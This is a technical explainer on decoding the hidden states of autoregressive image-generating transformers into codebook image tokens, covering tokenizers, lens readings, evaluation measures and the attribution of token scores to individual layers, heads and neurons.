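# Decoding a transformer's hidden states into image tokens to find which layers and components produce a visual output

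## Image tokens, codebooks and the transformers that predict them

Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words and word fragments. It gives every token a score and uses the scores to pick the next one. Some transformers generate images in the same way. Their vocabulary is a codebook, a fixed list of vectors. Each vector they pick fills one cell of a grid, and a separate network then turns the grid into pixels.

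A transformer that predicts image tokens ends its computation by scoring the entries in a codebook, a known list of visual pieces. Researchers can apply that last step to the model's intermediate states to look for the layers and components that produced a given piece of the image. The method does not carry over directly to diffusion models, which refine a whole noisy image in steps and usually have no codebook. This limits its usefulness, since standard token-by-token generators still trailed the leading diffusion models in image quality, according to *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

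### From pixels to a grid of indices

The separate network is the tokenizer, and researchers train it first. It consists of an encoder, the codebook and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, one per cell. The next step, vector quantization, swaps each of those vectors for the nearest entry of the codebook. Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced this design in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). Write u for the encoder's vector at one cell and c(1), …, c(K) for the K codebook vectors. Then

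z = argmin over k of ‖u − c(k)‖²

The index z is the cell's image token. The decoder receives c(z) in place of u at every cell and rebuilds the pixels from the whole grid. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* that the encoder's vectors depend on one another across the grid. A convolutional decoder also blends neighbouring cells, so an image token is not a self-contained tile.

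Training compares the decoder's output with the original image and adjusts all the parts to reduce the difference. Extra penalties pull the codebook vectors and the encoder's vectors towards each other. Choosing the nearest entry is a discontinuous step, so it has no usable gradient (the signal that shows how to change each weight). Training therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. The codebook stays fixed after training.

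*Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tokenizer of typical size, borrowed from Chameleon, Meta's 2024 model for text and images. It turns an image of 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of 32 × 32 cells, or 1,024 tokens, each from a codebook of 8,192 entries. The tokenizer of *Emu3* (2024) turns an image of the same size into 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768 entries. Predicting pixels directly would take far more computation. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Autoregressive Models in Vision* that the computation needed to generate an image element by element grows with the sixth power of its side, for a plain transformer without shortcuts. A tokenizer that shrinks each side by a factor of 16 therefore reduces the computation for generation by a factor of about 17 million.

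Codebooks have grown from 1,024 entries in early models to 262,144 in some later ones, because a larger codebook loses less detail, but many of the entries are nearly interchangeable. Guo, Zhang and Shieh (2025), in *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction*, grouped the vectors of a 16,384-entry codebook into 2,048 clusters of close neighbours. They let a model generate images, replaced every token with a random member of its cluster, and decoded the result. The pictures kept their structure and content, with small changes in detail. The researchers think this redundancy helps explain why a two-billion-parameter image model predicts the exact token less than 7% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

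So an analysis that relies on the identity of a single token is fragile. Testing whether a patch of fur comes out dark or light, for example, requires one set of tokens for dark fur and another for light fur.

### Inside the transformer

The transformer learns from the grids of indices that the tokenizer produces. At each position in a sequence, it holds a vector called the hidden state. This vector initially encodes the input at that position, and each layer then adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. Each head computes a weight for every position it has access to, then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions to the hidden state. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons computes a number from the current hidden state, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the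 state.

With x(l) for the hidden state after layer l, a(l) for the sum of that layer's attention heads and m(l) for its MLP layer, the bookkeeping is

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

This running sum is the residual stream. A layer can cancel what an earlier layer added, but only by adding its opposite. The heads, MLP layers and single neurons that add to the stream are the model's components, and a model has many of them. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LlamaGen, an image generator based on the design of the Llama language model. Its smallest version has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The much larger model in *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing institute BAAI, has 64 layers of 64 heads each, or 4,096 heads in total, and about 1.6 million MLP neurons.

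After the last layer L comes the output head. It rescales the hidden state to a standard size, an operation written here as norm, and compares the result with one stored row w(v) for every token v:

logit(v) = w(v) · norm(x(L))

A token's logit is its score, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. Feeding an earlier hidden state x(l) to the same output head gives a lens reading, the scores the model would produce if it stopped at layer l.

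LlamaGen runs twice before it picks each token, once with the class label or caption and once without. It scores candidate tokens by u + s(c − u), where c and u are the logits with and without the prompt and s sets how strongly the prompt counts. The chosen token therefore depends on hidden states from both runs, so decoding the states from one run accounts for only part of the choice.

### Three vectors for one image token

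An image token v can have up to three different vectors. The codebook vector c(v) is the decoder's input for a cell that holds v. The input embedding e(v) enters the transformer's residual stream at each position that holds v. The output head scores v by comparing the output row w(v) with the last hidden state.

A token's vectors all carry the same index, but they may have nothing else in common. *MaskBit* (Weber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tokenizer and the transformer share the indices but the transformer learns its own embeddings from scratch. The vectors often differ in length. The comparison below adds MAE-VQGAN, which Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022) trained in *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* to fill in missing parts of pictures with tokens from VQGAN, a widely used tokenizer.

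| Model | Codebook entries | Numbers in a codebook vector | Numbers in a hidden state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-VQGAN | 1,024 | 256 | 1,024 | Bar and colleagues; Weber and colleagues |
| LlamaGen | 16,384 | 8 | 768 to 3,200 | Sun and colleagues |
| Emu3.5 | 131,072 | 256 | 5,120 | *Emu3.5* |

Sun and colleagues gave LlamaGen short codebook vectors because cutting their length from 256 numbers to 8 raised the share of the codebook in use from 0.29% to 97%. In MAE-VQGAN, the hidden state and the list of token scores both happen to contain 1,024 numbers, but their positions do not correspond, so the seventeenth number of the hidden state does not represent token 17.

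Even if the lengths were equal, the geometry could differ. Neighbours in the codebook look alike, as the cluster experiment showed, but the transformer's training objective only compares predicted indices with correct ones, regardless of how similar two tokens look. Visually similar tokens may still end up with similar output rows because they occur in similar surroundings, but this would need to be measured in each model.

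Models also differ in which of the vectors they have:

- Liquid has the full set. Wu and colleagues gave an existing language model 8,192 new input embeddings and 8,192 new output rows.
- Janus-Pro, a model for both understanding and generating images, has no free-standing input embeddings. According to *Janus-Pro* (2025), a small adaptor network computes them from the codebook vectors, while a separate prediction head supplies the output rows.
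- MAE-VQGAN has output rows and no input embeddings for image tokens. Its input consists of patch embeddings, continuous vectors computed from pieces of the picture, an asymmetry that *Embracing Collaboration Over Competition* (2025) describes.
- Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss universities, has the reverse. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, added input embeddings for 131,072 image tokens and trained the model to predict such tokens in the first stage, but the released output head keeps only the rows for text. Nobody can read image tokens out of that head, although the model takes them in.

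The phrase "projecting a hidden state onto the codebook" is therefore ambiguous. It usually means applying the output head, whose rows are fitted during training to the model's own final hidden states. Taken literally, it means finding the nearest codebook vector, which requires an additional map if the hidden state and the codebook vectors have different lengths. It could also mean comparing the hidden state with the input embeddings. Training a new codebook on a model's activations to sort them into recurring patterns is a different technique, and it provides no decoder for turning the codebook's entries into images.

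### What a position predicts

To interpret a score, one has to know which cell it concerns, and that depends on how the model generates.

MAE-VQGAN predicts masked cells. The user lays out a canvas in four quarters: an example image, the same image after some operation (a black-and-white outline of the main object, for instance), a new image, and a blank. At 224 × 224 pixels and 16 × 16 pixels per cell, the canvas has 196 cells, and 49 of them are blank. For each blank cell, the model scores every codebook entry. The highest-scoring token in each cell then goes to the VQGAN decoder (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *PANICL*). The model makes all 49 choices at once, so no chosen token influences another, although attention lets the positions exchange information beforehand. Bar and colleagues chose to predict token scores rather than pixels because a softmax can spread its probability over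 several plausible completions. The model is from 2022, and research on visual prompting still built on it in 2026 (Luo, Wang and colleagues, *PromptHub*).

LlamaGen, Chameleon, Emu3 and Liquid, all from 2024, and Janus-Pro, from January 2025, generate image tokens one at a time, typically from left to right and top to bottom. The hidden state at each position predicts the next cell, so the state at row 3, column 5 yields scores for row 3, column 6. A map of the decoded tokens is therefore offset by one cell from the image unless the researcher shifts it. Row ends also need care, because Apertus 1.5 puts a marker between rows, and during its image-prediction stage the correct prediction after the last cell of a row was that marker.

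Each chosen token becomes input for all later positions. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model picked token 32 where the training image had token 5, and the picture still became a plausible cat. Continuing with token 34 kept the cat intact, while token 73 distorted it. What appears in one cell can therefore result from a token the model chose many cells earlier.

Emu3.5 is a more recent model in this line, with a single output vocabulary of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens. An optional fast mode predicts a whole image in parallel, with information flowing in both directions between cells, which makes generation about 20 times faster per image. Anyone who reads the model's hidden states has to record which mode generated the image, because each position has access to different information in the two modes.

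Tian and colleagues proposed a third order in 2024 with VAR, which predicts an image scale by scale. Its tokenizer shrinks the encoder's grid to a single cell, picks the nearest codebook entry, enlarges that vector to full size, passes it through a small convolution and subtracts the result from the encoder's grid. It repeats this on the remainder with finer and finer grids, up to full resolution. The decoder turns the sum of all scales into the image. Each position in the transformer predicts the token for its own cell at its own scale, and the transformer generates all tokens of one scale at once. The input at each position comes from the sum of the coarser scales, resized to the current grid. The class label is the starting input and also adjusts the normalisation inside the layers, which gives it a second route to every position.

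All scales of VAR share one codebook of 4,096 entries, but the visual meaning of an index depends on the scale. A token that shifts the entire picture at the coarsest scale corrects a small region at the finest. Text-to-image models of this type were still in use in late 2025, when *FasterVAR* (2025) proposed a way to speed them up.

Some newer designs no longer have one row per token. *Infinity* (2024), which also works scale by scale, represents a token as a string of bits and predicts the bits instead of a single index. Weber and colleagues predict groups of bits, so a 12-bit token split into two groups needs two lists of 64 scores instead of one list of 4,096. The binary tokenizer in *UniWeTok* (2026) has a nominal codebook of 2¹²⁸ entries, far more than any output head could list. In such models, a hidden state yields scores for bits or groups of bits, which a researcher has to combine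 to score a whole image token.

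## Reading an intermediate state as image tokens

Lens readings began with language models. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger applied the output head of GPT-2 to its intermediate states, found recognisable guesses at the next word, and called the technique the logit lens. As Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, point out, it requires no separately trained classifier, because the model already has an output head. The probability of token v after layer l is

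p(l, v) = softmax over v of [w(v) · norm(x(l))]

*LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) applies this formula to the language models Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Its software also captures the state between each layer's attention heads and its MLP, which splits each layer into two steps.

The method can work because every layer adds to the same running sum, so an intermediate state has as many numbers as the final one and the rows of the output matrix can score it. But the numbers may not mean the same thing at both depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings from the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

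In Llama 7B, *LayerSkip* (2024) found that early layers gave seemingly irrelevant words and that later layers converged on the final prediction, usually before the last layer. At one position, though, "range" was the top token as early as layer 7, lost the lead between layers 22 and 26, then regained it. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that later layers may overwrite a leading token, and that information the model uses later may not appear among the top tokens.

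### From hidden states to a picture

For an image generator, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on an image and record the hidden state at every position after every layer.
2. Choose a layer and a grid cell, and take the state at the position that predicts this cell.
3. Apply the final normalisation, with the same learned weights that the model uses after its last layer.
4. Apply the output head to get one score per token.
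5. Keep only the scores of image tokens.
6. Apply softmax to the remaining scores.
7. Repeat this for every cell, pick one token per cell, and pass the grid to the tokenizer's decoder.

Step 5 matters in models with a single vocabulary for words and images, such as Emu3.5. If an early state puts 99% of its probability on words, softmax over only the image tokens rescales the remaining 1% to 100%, which looks like a full prediction. It therefore helps to record the image tokens' share of the probability before dropping the words. Janus-Pro's image head outputs only image tokens, so it returns them for any state, including one that the model used to predict a word.

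Step 7 can either take the highest-scoring token or sample. MAE-VQGAN always takes the highest-scoring token, but most token-by-token generators sample. In *Grouped Speculative Decoding for Autoregressive Image Generation*, So, Shin and colleagues (2025) note that always taking the top token noticeably worsens the pictures from Lumina-mGPT, a text-to-image model, and they sampled from its 2,000 best candidates instead. A grid of top tokens may therefore look poor even at the last layer. The right comparison for an early layer's grid is the last layer's grid, also made from top tokens, rather than the image that the model generated.

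For models that run once with the prompt and once without it, a researcher can either read both states at layer l and combine the scores as the model does at its output, or read only the prompted run. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) used a strength of 7 for Liquid, which means multiplying the prompted scores by seven and subtracting six times the unprompted scores. This multiplies any difference between the two readings by seven, including differences that arise because early states fit the output head poorly. Reading only the prompted run avoids this but leaves out the unprompted run's effect on the output.

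MAE-VQGAN predicts all blank cells in one pass, so the picture from layer 6 is exactly what the model would produce if it stopped there. In a generator that works token by token, however, each layer-6 reading builds on earlier tokens that the full model chose. A model that stopped at layer 6 would have to continue from its own tokens, and would probably drift. He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this context matters in *REAR*. They gave a generator a fixed number of correct tokens, either all at the start of the image or scattered over it, and let it fill in the rest. With scattered tokens, the model's own errors entered the context earlier, and the finished images resembled the originals less.

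### Which cell a state refers to

In a masked model, the state at a cell predicts that cell's own token. MAE-VQGAN fills its blanks in one pass, but *MaskGIT* (2022) and its successors take several rounds. *Masked Generative Story Transformer with Character Guidance and Caption Augmentation* (Papadimitriou et al., 2024) describes how the most confident tokens are kept after each round and the others are masked again, so a reading belongs to a particular cell and round. Training computes the loss only on masked cells. The output head also returns scores for cells that already have their tokens, but the model wasn't trained to make those scores meaningful.

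In a next-token model, the reading for a cell comes from the position before it. If the grid has W columns and the order runs row by row, the cell in row r and column c has the number

t = (r − 1)W + c

and its reading comes from the state at t − 1. Janus-Pro's 576 tokens form a grid of 24 × 24. The first cell of row 5 is number 97, and its prediction comes from cell 96, at the far right of row 4. The prediction for cell 1 comes from the last position before the image, such as the end of the prompt or the class label.

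Next-scale models such as VAR again follow the same-cell rule within one scale. *HSI-VAR* (2026) explains that during training, an attention mask blocks all information from finer scales.

The decoder works on the sum of all the scales, so drawing a reading from one scale requires choosing what to put in the others. The coarser scales can hold the tokens the model finally chose, since those were already in place at that step. The finer scales should be left empty, because their final tokens add detail that the model computed later and correct for the coarse tokens it actually chose. The resulting picture is blurrier but contains nothing from later steps.

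### A small example and five measurements

As a small example, suppose a model has three image tokens, two layers, two numbers per hidden state and no normalisation. The output rows are (2, 0) for sky, (0, 2) for grass and (1, 1) for sand. At one cell, the state is (0.6, 1.2) after layer 1 and (2.5, 1.0) after layer 2. The score for sky after layer 1 is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the other scores are calculated the same way.

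| Token | Score, layer 1 | Probability, layer 1 | Score, layer 2 | Probability, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1.2 | 16% | 5.0 | 79% |
| Grass | 2.4 | 54% | 2.0 | 4% |
| Sand | 1.8 | 30% | 3.5 | 18% |

The top token changes from grass to sky. Five measurements describe the change, with v* for the final token and L for the last layer:

- **Rank of v\*.** Sky is third after layer 1 and first after layer 2.
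- **Probability of v\*.** It rises from 16% to 79%.
- **Entropy**, −Σ p(l, v) log₂ p(l, v). This measures how widely the probability is spread. It falls from 1.43 bits to 0.90, where three equally likely tokens would give 1.58. A low value means only that the layer favours few tokens, and they may be the wrong ones.
- **Divergence from the final distribution**, Σ p(L, v) log₂ [p(L, v) / p(l, v)]. It is 1.50 bits after layer 1 and always zero at the last layer.
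- **Settling layer**, the first layer from which v* stays on top until the end. Here it is layer 2. For the word "range" in Llama 7B it came after the relapse in layers 22 to 26, although the word had first led at layer 7.

Sand comes second at both layers because its row is the average of the other two rows. Its score is therefore always the average of their scores and can never be the highest outright, whatever the state is. Its rank is not evidence that the model treated sand as a likely output. Real output rows overlap in less obvious ways, and a token can rank high merely because its row resembles the top token's.

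Leaving out normalisation also affects the probabilities, because longer states give more extreme ones. The second state is about twice as long as the first. Scaling the first state to the same length would keep grass ranked first but raise its probability from 54% to 72%. Ranks do not depend on length, but probabilities and entropies from different layers are comparable only after normalisation.

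The "final token" can mean either the top-ranked token at the last layer or the token the model sampled. These often coincide in a language model but often differ in an image generator, where the sampled token may rank fortieth even at the last layer and so have no settling layer. Measurements of how a prediction forms should use the top-ranked token or the whole distribution, while a study of one particular image also has to track the sampled token.

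### When many tokens look alike

If 30 nearly interchangeable tokens for dark fur share 60% of the probability equally, each has 2%. An unrelated token with 3% then ranks first, even though dark fur is far more probable overall. The order within the group is just as misleading. If tiny differences shuffle the 30 tokens from one layer to the next, two layers that both assign most of the probability to fur may have the same top fur token only one time in 30.

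Divergence has the same weakness. Suppose an earlier layer also puts 60% on the group, but with 3.9% on each of 15 tokens and 0.1% on each of the other 15. Both layers give fur the same total probability, yet the different split within the group alone adds a full bit to the divergence.

Real models come close to this example. In Lumina-mGPT, So and colleagues found that the top token had less than 5% probability at 50% to 95% of positions, depending on the prompt. Probabilities were lower in hair, where many textures would look right, and higher in faces. Image quality hardly suffered when the researchers replaced half the tokens during generation with random picks from the top 100 candidates. *SJD-PAC* (2026) and *CASCADE* (2026), two papers on faster generation, still describe this spread of probability as an obstacle.

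He et al. used a codebook of only 1,024 entries, yet their baseline model's top token matched the correct one just 11.8% of the time on unseen photographs. They then replaced some of the wrong predictions with other wrong tokens whose codebook vectors were close to the correct token's. This kept the match rate the same by design, but the decoded images came closer to the originals. The model also assigned the new sequences lower likelihood. Visual quality can therefore improve while token agreement stays the same and likelihood falls.

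With photographs, the token treated as correct for a patch is partly arbitrary. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) reports that searching beyond the nearest codebook entries can find substantially different token sequences that reconstruct the image about equally well. A decoded token that differs from the one treated as correct may therefore still describe the patch well.

The simplest remedy is to add up probabilities within a group of tokens G:

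P(l, G) = Σ p(l, v) over all v in G

In the fur example this gives 60% at both layers. For a visual decision, such as dark fur against light fur, the useful quantity compares two groups A and B at the chosen cells:

D(l) = log P(l, A) − log P(l, B)

The log ratio log(P(l, A) / P(l, B)) is positive at layers where the dark-fur tokens (group A) are more probable than the light-fur tokens (group B), and it doesn't change when probability moves between tokens within a group. It also doesn't show how much probability lies outside the two groups, so the combined probability P(l, A) + P(l, B) should be reported with it. For example, an early layer may make dark fur ten times as probable as light fur while giving the two groups together a thousandth of the probability.

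Grouping tokens can make layers look more alike even if the groups are arbitrary. A proof by So and colleagues shows that grouping never increases the total variation between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Putting all tokens into one group would make every layer agree perfectly with the last layer. A rise in agreement therefore means little until researchers compare it with the rise from random groups of the same sizes.

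Choosing the groups is harder than adding them up. *LANTERN* (2024) decoded the five nearest and five farthest codebook entries to a token in LlamaGen, and the near ones looked similar while the far ones looked clearly different. But So and colleagues got poor results when they divided Lumina-mGPT's whole codebook into fixed clusters by distance. They found the vectors spread almost evenly, without natural gaps between clusters. Both findings can hold, since a token can have a few close lookalikes even if the whole codebook does not divide into neat classes. They suggest building groups around particular tokens and checking them by decoding, rather than dividing the whole codebook in advance.

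The solution So and colleagues propose forms new groups at every step from tokens with neighbouring probabilities, and excludes any that lie too far apart in the codebook. This would be a problem when comparing layers, because each layer would get its own groups. The groups have to come from one source, such as the last layer, and stay the same for every layer.

A researcher can also do without groups and weight each token by its codebook distance from the final one:

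E(l) = Σ p(l, v) ‖c(v) − c(v*)‖²

A nearly right token then adds little to E(l), and a very different one adds a lot. E(l) has no natural zero point, because even the last layer spreads its probability over several tokens, so its values at the last layer and for a uniform distribution should serve as the two ends of the scale. The measure also inherits the codebook's faults, as equal distances in the codebook may not correspond to equal visual differences after decoding.

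### What the picture can hide

A decoded picture is easier to grasp than thousands of probabilities, but the decoder blends neighbouring cells, which affects the picture. When So and colleagues decoded the same tokens with different numbers of rows present, the colours and fine details of the unchanged cells shifted.

The decoder can also make a disordered grid look plausible. In the experiment with random replacements, half the tokens changed and the picture still looked good. An early layer that had only narrowed a cell down to a hundred candidates could therefore yield an equally convincing image. Showing each cell's entropy beside the picture would reveal this uncertainty. Drawing several samples from the same layer would too, because the layer has not fixed the details that change between samples.

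A researcher can test what a single reading contributes by replacing the tokens in one region of the finished grid with those from layer l, then decoding both grids and comparing the images. The rest of the grid is unchanged, so the decoder has its usual context around the region. Decoding a third grid, with random tokens in the same region, shows how much that context alone improves the region's appearance.

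Early readings from next-token models can also mislead, because early states still resemble the token at their own position, and in images the next cell often looks much like the current one. If the output head returned the current token, the decoded grid would be the finished image moved one cell to the right. The first layers would seem to have the complete layout already, when they had only passed on their input. In flat areas such as sky, where neighbouring cells may hold identical tokens, copying would even count as an exact match. Scoring each reading against both the current and the next token, and leaving out cells where the two are the same, tests for this copying.

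Copying the input may not produce such a clean picture. LayerSkip attributes the irrelevant words decoded from Llama 7B's early layers to the input token still being present in the hidden state, and that model's output rows differ from its input embeddings. An image generator with the same difference could decode leftover input as noise, so a meaningless first picture does not prove that the early layers contain nothing about the image.

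### Layer-by-layer evidence from image generators

Few published studies use a generator's own output head to decode hidden states into image tokens at each layer. There are no established figures for the final image token's rank at each layer, or for the layer where the prediction typically settles. Several studies have made similar measurements.

In *iFSQ*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between LlamaGen's hidden states and its input embeddings. For each layer, they averaged the similarity to the current token and, separately, to the next one. Similarity to the current token fell with depth, while similarity to the next token rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers, in models of two sizes and at two resolutions. They describe this as a switch from encoding the input to predicting what follows.

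The rise came at about the same depth at which the states grew more similar to the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. The correlation between the two was 0.47 for the smaller model at the lower resolution and 0.79 at the higher one. This is evidence that the states come to represent the next piece of the image. But the model scores tokens using output rows, which differ from input embeddings, so a state could give the right token a high score without pointing in the direction of that token's input embedding.

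He and colleagues compared hidden states with codebook vectors instead. Because the two have different numbers of dimensions, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities among hidden states match those among the corresponding codebook vectors. Similarity to the current token's vector was highest at the input and fell steadily. Similarity to the next token's vector peaked around layer 15, about three-quarters of the way through the model, and dropped in the final layers.

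A lens reading would not show the drop, because it matches the output at the last layer by construction. He and colleagues think the last layers reshape the state to separate competing tokens, a task for which codebook vectors may be poor targets. If so, a search for the nearest codebook vector would work best some way before the end, in the same layers where its results differ from the output head's. However, CKA compares whole collections of states, so it cannot identify which token any single state would decode to.

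The two studies used different models and different reference vectors, but both found that the shift towards the next token happens in the later part of the network. It is therefore reasonable to expect the same in lens readings. Neither study shows when a particular cell settles.

Early-exit methods, such as LayerSkip, aim to save computation by stopping before the last layer when the answer is already clear. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) gives the rule for language models, which is to compute the lens reading at each layer and stop at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. Designers of such a system need to know how often the early token matches the final one, which a lens study measures. Exiting early also changes the run, because later positions need states from layers that the model skipped.

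For images, the published early-exit results mostly leave out token agreement:

- *Progressive Supernet Training for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) ran a large VAR model with half its layers at some of its ten scales. It measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The full model scored 1.95. Halving the depth at the three coarsest scales gave 12.91, at the next three 8.5, and at the four finest 5.42.
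- *Frequency-Aware Autoregressive Modeling for Efficient High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) lets individual cells of a next-scale model exit early. The test is how much the hidden state changes at the sixteenth block. Most cells in smooth regions exit, and cells with fine detail continue.
- *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) applied LayerSkip to Chameleon and made it 1.43 times faster at captioning and 1.83 times faster at answering questions about images. Both outputs are words. It gives no LayerSkip result for generating images.

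The VAR figures suggest that coarse tokens, which fix the layout, depend more on the deep layers than fine tokens do. Another possible explanation is that a wrong token affects every later step, so the same error rate does more damage at coarse scales, which have more steps after them. We could separate the two explanations by using a lens to count how often the half-depth token, or its group, matches the final one at each scale.

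The exits in smooth regions fit the idea that easy cells settle sooner, but a cell's state and its token can stabilize at different points. A small change in the state can reverse the order of two tokens with close scores, and a large change can leave the top-scoring token the same.

Chameleon's speed-up is even weaker evidence about ordinary image generators, because LayerSkip needs further training to make early layers usable with the output head. That training took 50,000 steps on 64 processors. If early layers decode into good image tokens afterward, this shows that they can learn to do so, but they may never have done so in the original model.

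*The Elephant in the Question* produced pictures from individual layers of Liquid and Janus-Pro by intervention, without projecting hidden states onto image tokens. It inserted a hidden state from a text question into the prompt "a photo of a thing", in place of "thing", and let the model generate an image. In Liquid, a state from layer 8 at the last word of a description produced an image of the described object in 12 of 13 questions. The picture shows what the rest of the model can make of the inserted state over a full generation run, whereas a lens reading scores image tokens directly from the state.

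## Dividing a token's score among layers, heads and neurons

A lens reading shows the layer at which a token gets the highest score, but not which part of that layer caused the change. If sky overtakes grass between layers 1 and 2, the cause could be any of layer 2's attention heads or its MLP. Direct attribution splits the token's final score into one number per component, and in many models these numbers add up exactly to the score.

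### From a sum of outputs to a sum of scores

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the last hidden state at a position is the starting vector plus everything the layers added there:

x(L) = x(0) + Σ a(l) + Σ m(l)

The sums run over all layers, and x(0) is the vector that enters the first layer. The output head takes the dot product of w(v) with the normalised state. The dot product distributes over sums, so only the normalisation prevents the score from splitting directly into one term for each vector in the sum.

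In models built like Llama, normalisation divides the state by r, the root mean square of its numbers, and multiplies each number by a learned weight. The difficulty is r, which depends on all the components together. But r is a single number, and anyone who has run the model can look up its value. With r held at that value and γ for the learned weights, the adjusted output row is

w′(v) = γ ∘ w(v) / r

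where ∘ multiplies two vectors number by number. The score becomes

logit(v) = w′(v) · x(0) + Σ w′(v) · a(l) + Σ w′(v) · m(l)

Each term is the direct attribution of one part of the model. The terms must add up to the model's actual score, apart from rounding, so a mistake in the code is easy to catch. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same decomposition for language models, where it was first used in 2021.

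VAR uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the state's numbers. Subtracting each component's own average separately gives the same total. If a layer or the normalisation adds a constant vector, that vector is a separate term in the sum, because no head or neuron produced it.

### Heads, source positions and neurons

The attention term splits by head, since a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Each head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its term splits further by position. If α(s) is the head's attention weight on position s and u(s) is the vector it takes from that position, then position s contributes α(s) w′(v) · u(s).

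*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses this finer split to compare two sources of text within a prompt. In an image generator, the positions would be the words of the prompt and the earlier cells. The split would show how much of the score for sky came through one head from the word "beach", and how much from the cell above. But the state at the cell above may already contain information from the prompt, so the split shows only the last position the information passed through, not where it originated.

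Software often stores a head's output before the layer's output matrix has converted it into the coordinates of the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested the effect of skipping this matrix. They ran the language model GPT-2-medium on 100 factual prompts and compared each head's top 50 words with the top 50 of the final prediction. Without the matrix, the two lists were unrelated. With it, their overlap grew with depth and dropped somewhat in the last layers. Skipping the matrix would be harder to notice in an image generator, because a reader can't tell wrong token indices from right ones by looking at them.

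An MLP layer splits by neuron. A neuron with activation g and fixed vector o contributes

g × (w′(v) · o)

The part in brackets depends on the image only through the scale r, so it can serve as a table of which tokens each neuron promotes. For Emu3.5, with about 1.6 million neurons and 131,072 image tokens, the full table would have about 210 billion entries, but comparing two tokens takes only one number per neuron.

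### Sky minus grass

The toy model with three image tokens illustrates the calculation. It has no normalisation, and its output rows are (2, 0) for sky and (0, 2) for grass. Layer 1 consists of head A and the first MLP, and layer 2 consists of head B and the second MLP.

| Component | Output | Sky | Grass | Sky minus grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Head A | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.6 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
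| First MLP | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Head B | (1.4, −0.2) | 2.8 | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| Second MLP | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | (2.5, 1.0) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Head A raises the score for grass by 1.8 and the score for sky by only 0.6, so it makes sky less probable relative to grass, even though its value in the sky column is positive. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. The difference between two tokens' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a total difference of 3.0 in favor of sky makes it about 20 times as probable as grass.

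Taking the difference between two tokens' scores also cancels any contribution that is the same for both. This can remove the effect of neurons like those Katz and Belinkov found in GPT-2, which are active on every input and can add a lot to a token's score in every run.

If there is no obvious competitor, a researcher can subtract the average score of all tokens instead. Most tokens in a codebook of 16,384 entries are implausible at any given cell, so this method mostly shows which components separate plausible tokens from implausible ones. It gives little information about why the model scored one plausible token higher than another.

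The contributions do not work well as percentages. Head B contributes 3.2 to a total of 3.0, or 107%, because the other contributions sum to −0.2. If the total were close to zero, the percentages would be enormous.

Related comparisons are not independent evidence. Sand's row is the average of the sky and grass rows, so each component's contribution to sky minus sand is exactly half its contribution to sky minus grass. Real codebooks with many similar tokens will show the same repetition to a lesser degree.

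Subtracting head B's output from the final state leaves (1.1, 1.2), which puts grass ahead by 0.2. In a model with root-mean-square normalisation, r would also fall from 1.90 to 1.15, making all remaining scores about 65% larger than those computed with the frozen scale, but the sign of the difference would stay the same. A more serious problem is that the second MLP computed its output from a state that already included head B's output. Without head B, the MLP might have added something else, and only an experiment on the model can show whether it would.

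### Defining a visual decision

Janus-Pro generates each image as a grid of 576 cells, and *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) gives the model's codebook size as 16,384. Each image therefore has more than nine million token scores, each divisible among thousands of heads and neurons. For a readable result, a researcher has to specify which choice the attribution should explain.

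A visual decision consists of a set of grid cells and two sets of tokens, A and B. For example, in the choice between dark and light fur, the cells would cover part of the animal's body, A would contain dark-fur tokens, and B would contain light-fur tokens. In a next-token model, the tokens before each cell should be the same for both outcomes. Otherwise, the comparison also measures the effect of different earlier choices. In VAR, each cell also needs a scale, because the same token has different effects at different scales.

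The simplest summary is the difference between the mean scores of the two sets:

D(mean) = mean of logit(v) over A − mean of logit(v) over B

This is the dot product of the normalised state with a single direction, the average output row of A minus the average output row of B. Each component contributes the dot product of its own output with that direction, adjusted for normalisation, and the contributions still sum exactly to the total.

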